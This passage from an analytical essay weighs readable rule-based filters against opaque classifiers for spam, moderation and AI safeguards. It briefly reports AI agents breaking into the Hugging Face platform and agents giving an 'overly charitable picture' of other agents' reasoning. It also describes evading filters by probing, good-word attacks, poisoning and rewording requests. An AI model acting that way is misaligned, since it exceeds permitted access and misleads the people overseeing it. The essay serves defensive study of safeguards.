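1. It finds the rules that match a new post and collects their exemplars. If no rule matches, it picks exemplars at random.
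2. One neural network turns the post into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the exemplars.
3. The filter measures how similar the two lists are. If they are similar enough, it flags the post.
4. To explain the decision, it displays the rules that match the post, and the exemplars closest to it along with their rules.

Training adjusts both networks to reduce

loss = ½ × (Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²)

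Here Y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, D is the distance between the post and the exemplars, and m is a chosen margin. Suppose m is 0.5 and D is 0.2. A hateful post then has a loss of 0.02, which training reduces by moving the post closer to the exemplars. A harmless post has a loss of 0.045, which training reduces by moving the post away until D reaches 0.5. The model can thus learn that a post is harmless even if it contains a listed word, or hateful even if it contains none.

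Clarke and colleagues compared this filter with the word list alone and with an ordinary classifier built on the same language model:

| Test collection | Word list: precision, recall | Ordinary classifier: precision, recall | Rule By Example: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 75.5%, 68.7% | 79.5%, 85.4% | 79.0%, 89.1% |
| Wikipedia comments | 16.4%, 36.1% | 51.0%, 67.4% | 50.8%, 74.6% |
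| Reddit posts | 58.6%, 19.3% | 51.9%, 41.7% | 48.4%, 46.8% |

The Wikipedia result is the clearest, because precision was almost the same for the two learned filters. The rules helped the model catch about 51 more of the 712 hateful comments. On Reddit, precision fell as recall rose, so the rules may have mainly made the filter flag more content.

The explanations account for less of the decision than they appear to, because the filter searches for a matching rule only after it has flagged the post, and the rule alone would not have been enough to flag it. In one case, the rule displayed for a comment objecting to gay people on television was that the text contained "so" and "gay". Many friendly comments contain both words, and the model might well let them through. It distinguishes them from this comment using the networks' weights. In another case, the rule was a single insult and the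 exemplar was a remark about tuna.

The researchers say that moderators can extend the filter to cover a new form of abuse by adding a rule and one exemplar, without retraining. That would make it much easier to repair than an ordinary classifier, but their main experiments measure accuracy and do not test such edits.

A later study, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), tests whether a model can tell if an item breaks a community's rules and, if so, which one. Half the items in its test of large Reddit communities broke no rule, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 50%. One model scored 53.6% when it received every rule. It scored 58.2% when it received only the rules that similar past cases supported, mostly because it cleared more harmless items. However, the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 44% to 29%.

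### Conditions for trusting a classifier

People can use rules to limit when a model may act, instead of using them to train it. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people chose words that identified comments on which a classifier seemed reliable. The filter reported a comment only if it contained one of these words and the classifier judged it toxic.

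Like requiring two filters to agree, adding a word condition to a classifier can't catch anything that the classifier misses. But the most useful words may be ones that nobody would put on an ordinary blocklist. On Wikipedia comments, "you" would have been useless as a rule by itself, but it worked well as a condition because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

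The researchers recruited 240 people online, most of whom knew little about moderation. Each wrote at least ten rules for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments. A quarter of them wrote ordinary rules that reported every comment with a listed word. The rest could see the classifier's decisions while they searched for words, and some also saw explanations of those decisions. Everyone could earn a bonus that rose with each toxic comment their rules reported and fell with each harmless one.

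The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments and did much worse on Reddit. Even with its threshold raised to 0.93, its precision was only 58%. The researchers had earlier tried a version on a live Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to switch it off because of false positives.

On both sites, the conditions gave higher precision than the classifier alone. They also beat the ordinary word rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the classifier's most important words did worse than people who had no classifier. The list seems to have led some of them to choose a common swear word that Reddit users often write without meaning harm.

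These results are about precision, not recall. Lai and colleagues assumed that volunteer moderators have too little time to look for every toxic comment, so the filter ignores comments that don't meet the conditions. An operator who needs high recall would have to send those comments to people or to another filter.

The conditions are easy to read, but wrong flags are easier to fix than misses. If the classifier wrongly flags comments containing a certain word, a moderator can safely delete that word from the conditions. Adding a word helps with a miss only if the classifier already judges the comment toxic.

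### A logic tree with a language model

Newer designs rely more on the readable part of the filter. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared ways for people to build their own filters and found that writing rules gave them a stronger sense of transparency and control than writing instructions for a language model. It suggested splitting a complex instruction into separate conditions and asking the model about each one.

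von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested a filter of this kind on the German law against incitement to hatred. A lawyer first draws the law as a tree of yes-or-no questions. In simplified form, a post breaks the law if

attack AND protected target AND likely to disturb the public peace

where "attack" means incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A language model answers each question separately, using a short legal note written for that question. An ordinary program then combines the answers.

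One test post called for ethnic Germans to be wiped out, using the derogatory word "potatoes" for them. Under von Cossel's reading of the law, the post attacks a protected target but is not likely to disturb the public peace, because Germans are the majority in Germany. It is therefore legal under this provision. Someone who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

The main test used 868 German posts on which two non-lawyers had agreed. Von Cossel also gave each model the whole task in a single prompt, once with the same legal material and once without:

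| Model | Logic tree: precision, recall | One prompt with legal material: precision, recall | One prompt without it: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86%, 89% | 49%, 69% | 35%, 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83%, 84% | 34%, 99% | 37%, 91% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73%, 14% | 29%, 100% | 33%, 97% |

With Mistral Large, the tree raised precision from the short prompt's 35% to 86%, with the same recall. Among these designs, this is the best evidence that a readable structure can make a filter more accurate rather than less. When the models were given the whole task at once, they tended to flag posts that were offensive but legal.

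The GPT-5 mini result shows the danger of the strict logic. A single wrong "no" to a required question clears an illegal post. With three such questions, each independently answered correctly 95% of the time, recall is at most 0.95³, or about 86%. Recall is far lower for a model that tends to answer "no".

Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method. A smaller test was less favourable. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, GPT-4o with the tree had a precision of 62% and a recall of 89%, but only nine of the posts were illegal. Building the tree and its notes took about three hours, and refining them on about 50 other posts took four or five more. That is little time for one law, but it would add up for a platform with hundreds of rules.

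*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) provides independent evidence that language models are bad at combining rules. It tested models on 2,166 cases with images and text, using 93 rules from platforms' published policies. The models were better at recognising what was in a case than at working out how the rules interacted, and giving them the rules explicitly did not consistently help. A program can combine the rules instead, if people have written the tree correctly. The models also had trouble judging whether they had enough evidence to decide, and a tree that accepts only "yes" or "no" does not help with that.

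### What each design keeps

The entries below are judgements. They assume that an auditor can see the rules, which is not true of Discord's.

| Design | Recall | Legibility | Traceability | Repairability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a word classifier that both add points, as in SpamAssassin | Higher than with the rules alone | High for the tests, lower for the points | High for the tests that matched, lower for the word classifier | High for the tests, low for the word classifier |
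| Keyword list that chooses what a classifier reviews | Never above the list's | High for the list, none for a neural classifier | Shows why the classifier reviewed an item, not why it blocked it | High for the list, low for the classifier |
| Published thresholds on a classifier's scores, as at Bluesky | Depends on the scores and on which of them the rules use | High for the rules, none for the scores | Leads to a score and a threshold, but no further | High for thresholds and exceptions, low for wrong scores |
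| Rule By Example | Somewhat higher than an ordinary classifier's | High for the rules, none for how the model applies them | Low, because the filter looks up the rule afterwards | Possibly high, but the evidence is thin |
| Conditional delegation | Never above the classifier's | High for the conditions, none for the classifier | Leads to a listed word, but not to the reason for the classifier's verdict | High for false positives, low for misses |
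| Logic tree with a language model | High with some models, very low with others | High for the tree and notes, none for how the model answers | Leads to a particular question, but not to the reason for the answer | High for the tree, uncertain for edits to the notes |

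## Whether the history supports a general tradeoff, premise by premise

The history of content filters suggests an argument about AI safeguards:

1. People can audit rules but cannot audit classifiers.
2. At equal precision, classifiers catch more than rules do.
3. No readable model can close the gap.
4. What held for spam and moderation also holds for AI safeguards.

Therefore, AI developers must choose between safeguards that people can inspect and safeguards with high recall.

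The conclusion depends on every premise. If people can audit a learned classifier, or if a readable model can catch as much as an unreadable one, developers can have both auditability and recall. If AI safeguards differ enough from spam filters, the history is a poor guide to them.

### People can audit rules but cannot audit classifiers

The premise holds best for repairs. Administrators stopped SpamAssassin's 2010 date fault by adding one line, and nobody can correct a neural network that way. But people who can read a rule may still misjudge its effects, as moderators did in the ModSandbox experiment. Outsiders also could not read the rules of most web filters, because the vendors kept them secret.

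Secrecy and carelessness are not inherent to rules, and a published list with good testing tools would avoid both. But an auditor can use most of the same tools on a classifier. They can sample its decisions to estimate its error rates, and change one word at a time for clues to why it blocked a text.

Testing cannot give assurance about cases that nobody has tested. If an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 500 decisions, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, and all the errors could concern one political subject. A reader can confirm in seconds that a whole-word list lacks the word "union" and so cannot block a message for containing it, but nobody can confirm the same thing about a neural classifier, however many messages they try.

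### At equal precision, classifiers catch more than rules do

In three tests on email and Wikipedia, learned classifiers caught 1.1 to 1.7 times as much as rules or word lists, at nearly the same precision. The tests are few and old, but classifiers have since become much better at using context, so their lead on such text has probably grown.

Deep Ignorance is not a clear counterexample to the tradeoff. Its keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but at low precision, and the paper does not report what a classifier would have caught at the same precision. It is also unclear whether the tradeoff holds for filters that must almost never flag something wrongly, because the tests of Wikipedia's rule-based bots and of learned detectors at nearly perfect precision were too different to compare.

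### No readable model can close the gap

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS learned the following rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

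- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules had about the same true and false positive rates as COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

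share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also argues that accurate readable models are likely to exist in many fields, because a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Finding it may take a lot of computing and expert work, but the effort can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice mistakes in the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting problems found through the readable models helped considerably more.

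This evidence comes mostly from tables, so it may not apply to text. Rudin makes the claim most firmly for data with "naturally meaningful features", such as a person's age or number of prior offences. Text does not come in that form. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and a person or a program has to work it out before a simple rule can use it. The argument about many equally good models is also weaker for a platform with billions of labels, because more data rules out more models.

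Even on tables, readable models often lose a little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which the best readable method was on average less than 5% behind the best opaque one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested Rudin's claim and found some evidence against it. The best opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable model that added up a separate curve for each feature. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables and found no stable ranking for classification, so developers have no single readable method to rely on.

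### Readable models for text

Some newer text classifiers are partly readable, and they lose very little accuracy. The toxicity filter that Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) describe in *Gated Concept Adapters* works like this:

1. A neural network reads a comment through a series of layers.
2. Small added components turn the numbers in several layers into "concept" values, most of them close to zero.
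3. The filter multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. After training, a language model gives each concept a name, based on the phrases that activate it most.

The filter's F1 for toxicity was 70.8%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary classifier built on the same network. To check that the filter used its concepts, the researchers removed those that most supported a correct "toxic" classification. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 points when they removed the same number of concepts at random.

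Ranjbar and colleagues also used the concepts to make the score change less when one identity term was swapped for another. They adjusted how much each concept counted, without retraining the network. This cut the average change by nearly half, but F1 fell from 70.8% to 69.8%, so the adjustment affected other decisions too.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similarly small loss, with results within 1% of opaque models on large text collections. But a person can read only the last step of these filters, because a neural network computes the concept values, just as Hive's classifier computes the scores that Bluesky's rules use. Ranjbar and colleagues also warn that a generated name can sound plausible even when there is little evidence for it.

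Another approach is to ask a language model several named questions about each item and weight the answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that this usually ranked items no better than asking one question in several wordings, but it let people see which answer had caused a mistake. However, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign when the researchers resampled the data, so it was unclear whether a "yes" to the other questions counted for or against the verdict.

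Fully readable filters have improved as well, because language models can now write the rules. In Kumar, Cohen and Cohen's *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), a program called CLIPPER shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, which may be a regular expression. It tests the rule on all the training data and gives it

½ × ln(p / q)

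points, leaving aside a small correction. Here p and q are the shares of the training weight that lie on the target items and the harmless items the rule matches. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.02, the rule is worth about 1.35 points. CLIPPER then increases the weight of the examples that the rules still get wrong and asks for another rule. The finished filter adds up points, as SpamAssassin does, and no longer needs the language model.

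With 750 training examples, the error rates were:

| Collection | CLIPPER | Rules found by an older search program | Decision-tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Spam comments on YouTube | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |

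CLIPPER did best on spam, where a few words and patterns identify many messages, and much worse on reviews, where the same words can express praise or disappointment. These comparisons are all with other readable models, so they do not measure the gap between CLIPPER and a neural classifier, but error rates of 19% to 25% leave plenty of room for one to do better.

The premise is too strong, because a readable model's failure today doesn't prove that none can succeed. A weaker version is still defensible. Readable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones on tabular data, and a text filter can make its last step readable with little loss of performance, but none of these results shows a fully readable filter matching a neural one on disguised or context-dependent abuse.

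### When evaders can read the rules

A readable filter could match a classifier in a test and still catch less in use, because people who know the rules can avoid them. SpamAssassin's developers faced this problem because their rules are public. In SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, contributor Loren Wilton reports that a rule posted on the users' mailing list would lose about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours. Rules in the project's files did not lose effectiveness in this way, even though anyone could download them. Perhaps spammers read the list but not the files. Wilton's claims were based on impressions, not measurements.

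Other public rules lasted for years. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* cites a rule for the words "My Wife, Jody", which came from a chain letter that people had copied since the 1990s. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) gives another example, a message-format rule that matched 17% of the project's spam and none of its legitimate mail. Many spammers bought their software, so even after someone worked out how to avoid such a rule, these spammers had to wait for a new version.

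Evaders who can run a filter can test messages against it without being able to read it. In February 2005, Smith described in the mailing-list post *Slightly OT* a bulk-mail program with SpamAssassin built in, which let senders test their messages before sending them. They could do the same with a neural classifier whose weights were public. The risk therefore comes from publishing a filter, whether or not anyone can read it. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the rules to auditors confidentially instead of publishing them.

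In response to the worry about gaming, Rudin argues that people can game a score only if it measures the wrong thing. If a credit score is well designed, anyone who raises their score has become a better borrower. This argument is weak for most content filters, because a spammer who rewords a message is still sending spam. It works better for rules about things that are hard to change, such as sending mail through hijacked home computers.

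### Hidden filters and Bayesian poisoning

Secrecy did not protect filters for long either. In the early 2000s spammers began adding random text to their messages, which defeated filters that recognised copies of known spam. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the spammers were targeting open-source filters of this type. Then they read in a spamming program's documentation that the random text was meant to get past AOL's secret filter. The spammers had probably worked out its method by trial and error.

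In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well spammers could evade learned filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They estimated that an attacker with no access to the filters could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 to 149 words per message. An attacker who could send test messages would need between 9 and 29 words. The filter that required only 9 was the more accurate one in normal use, where it missed 31% less spam than the other. Retraining on the altered messages brought both filters back to about their original performance.

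Both filters added up a weight for each word. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* also presents efficient ways to reverse-engineer hidden filters of this kind. Neural classifiers are harder to reverse-engineer, but people can still probe them, as visitors to Anthropic's public demonstration did.

"Bayesian poisoning" meant adding words to spam to mislead a naive Bayes filter or corrupt what it learned. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while those selling Bayesian filters said it did not.

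In the published experiments, random words hardly ever helped spammers, but carefully chosen ones sometimes did. Attacks worked much better when the spammer could find out which messages had arrived, for example through an image that loaded when the recipient opened the email. Blocking such images cut off that information.

Poisoning could also make a filter block good mail. If spam contains enough ordinary words and users report it, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. In two tests, this reduced precision from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. Graham-Cumming instead flooded a filter with one-word messages to dilute its evidence against real spam. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 spam messages delivered.

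A filter that learns from its users can be poisoned, a weakness that a fixed list of rules does not have. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", which was somewhat too optimistic. Later researchers showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training mail could make one learned filter unusable.

For both kinds of filter, the best defence was to update faster than the spammers. SpamAssassin's founder, Justin Mason, wanted to get new rules to users quickly instead of hiding them, and retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Publishing rules probably lowers recall somewhat, but nobody in this debate measured by how much.

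### What held for spam and moderation also holds for AI safeguards

Spam filtering and AI safeguards differ in at least five ways that matter here:

| | Spam filtering | AI safeguards | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | High, often more than half of all mail | Probably tiny | Weakens it |
| Cost of one miss | Slight irritation | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe | Strengthens the need for recall, but makes false positives more acceptable |
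| Labels from users | Plentiful | Scarce, especially for misses | Weakens it |
| Speed of feedback | Hours | Weeks, or never | Weakens it |
| Skill of the adversary | Mixed, with many users of bought software | Mixed, but a few experts may be enough | Strengthens it for chatbots, but not for filters on training data |

**Base rate.** Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites research collections in which 16.6% to 88.2% of the mail was spam. Requests for help with weapons are surely far rarer. If one exchange in 100,000 were such a request, and the filters had the error rates that Cormack and Lynam measured on email, only about 0.5% of the exchanges flagged by SpamAssassin's rules would be real requests for weapons help, and about 0.6% of those flagged by its word classifier. Neither filter would be usable for outright blocking. A chatbot needs a much lower false positive rate, and the email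 results are little help in predicting which method would do better at that rate.

**Cost of one miss.** An operator who wants to minimise the total harm should flag an item if the probability that it is a target exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

For email, Fawcett supposes that a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, so the filter should flag a message only if it is at least 91% likely to be spam. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and a developer can hardly accept low recall. But readable filters also benefit from this ratio, because they can often catch more if the operator tolerates more false positives, as with the list in Deep Ignorance. The number of false positives an operator can allow is limited by the patience of harmless users, such as biologists who keep losing access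 to the best model.

**Labels from users.** Spam filters learned from users who reported the spam that reached their inboxes. Someone who gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has no reason to report it. Developers compensate with examples written by a language model, but those cover only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include. Classifiers may therefore lack some of the advantage with chatbots that they had with email.

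**Speed of feedback.** A new kind of spam showed up in thousands of inboxes within hours. A company may learn of a successful attack on its chatbot only if a tester reports it or the company finds it in its records, whereas the attacker knows at once whether the chatbot answered. Retraining cannot fix a weakness until someone notices it, but a new rule can then take effect the same day, so slow feedback is a reason to keep some rules alongside the classifier.

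**Skill of the adversary.** According to SpamAssassin's developers, many spammers used pirated programs that they could not update. Spammers also had to get past a filter repeatedly to make money, which gave its owners many chances to notice. A person who wants instructions for a weapon may need to succeed only once and can reword or translate the request as often as they like, so a keyword list is a poor defence. A list can work well for filtering scientific papers in training data, because people who wrote those papers years ago were not trying to evade a filter.

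The premise is therefore most plausible for filters on live conversations, and even there it depends more on attackers' ability to defeat a word list than on the old measurements. The history of spam is a poor guide to filtering training data.

### Accepting lower recall, or not

Even if all four premises were true, developers could still use a readable list for some subjects and a classifier for others, or combine the two. In the Bluesky audit, published thresholds let outsiders sort the misses they found by cause, even though the classifier was secret. But every such design has a point beyond which nobody can read the reason for a decision, and people disagree about how much recall to give up to move it.

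Some investigators have preferred readable rules even when an AI model was available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used simple regular expressions to sort messages when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kumar and colleagues point out that AI agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had seen such agents give "an overly charitable picture" of other agents' reasoning. An investigator can check a regular expression for this kind of bias, and it applies the same test to every message.

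People who would accept lower recall can also argue that outsiders have to take an opaque safeguard's high recall partly on trust. Its developer measured it on known attacks, and outsiders often cannot repeat the test. A readable filter might catch less, but its owner can give a blocked user a reason, and cannot easily hide a forbidden subject from anyone allowed to read the rules. This matters most when the owner might abuse the filter, as with political speech.

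The opposing argument is that a readable reason does not help the victims of an attack the filter missed. Auditors can still measure an opaque filter's performance and test its decisions one by one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* partly supports this view, since an opaque model with separate explanations kept its higher accuracy and revealed nearly as much as the readable model would have. AI companies have in practice taken this side on biological weapons, where they rely on neural classifiers.

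The choice between a readable filter and an opaque one can depend on how much harm a missed attack does. Suppose the readable filter catches 80% of attacks and the opaque one catches 95% at the same false positive rate. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 get past the readable filter and 50 get past the opaque one. A discussion forum might accept 150 more insults in order to tell every blocked user which rule they broke. But if one successful attempt in 1,000 led to a disaster, choosing the readable filter would raise the expected number of disasters from 0.05 to 0.2, which few people would accept.

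Rudin's paper mainly proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well, so it does not ask anyone to accept such a loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the company must prove that no readable model performs as well, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely if ever qualify. For live AI safeguards, that requirement could leave a developer without its best filter while it tried to produce the proof.

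Rudin's weaker proposal would fit AI safeguards better. It would require a company that uses an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. An AI developer could publish the recall of the best keyword list, rule set or logic tree it can build, measured at its classifier's false positive rate. Building one need not cost much. In tests on small tables of data, CLIPPER learned a set of rules for about four cents.
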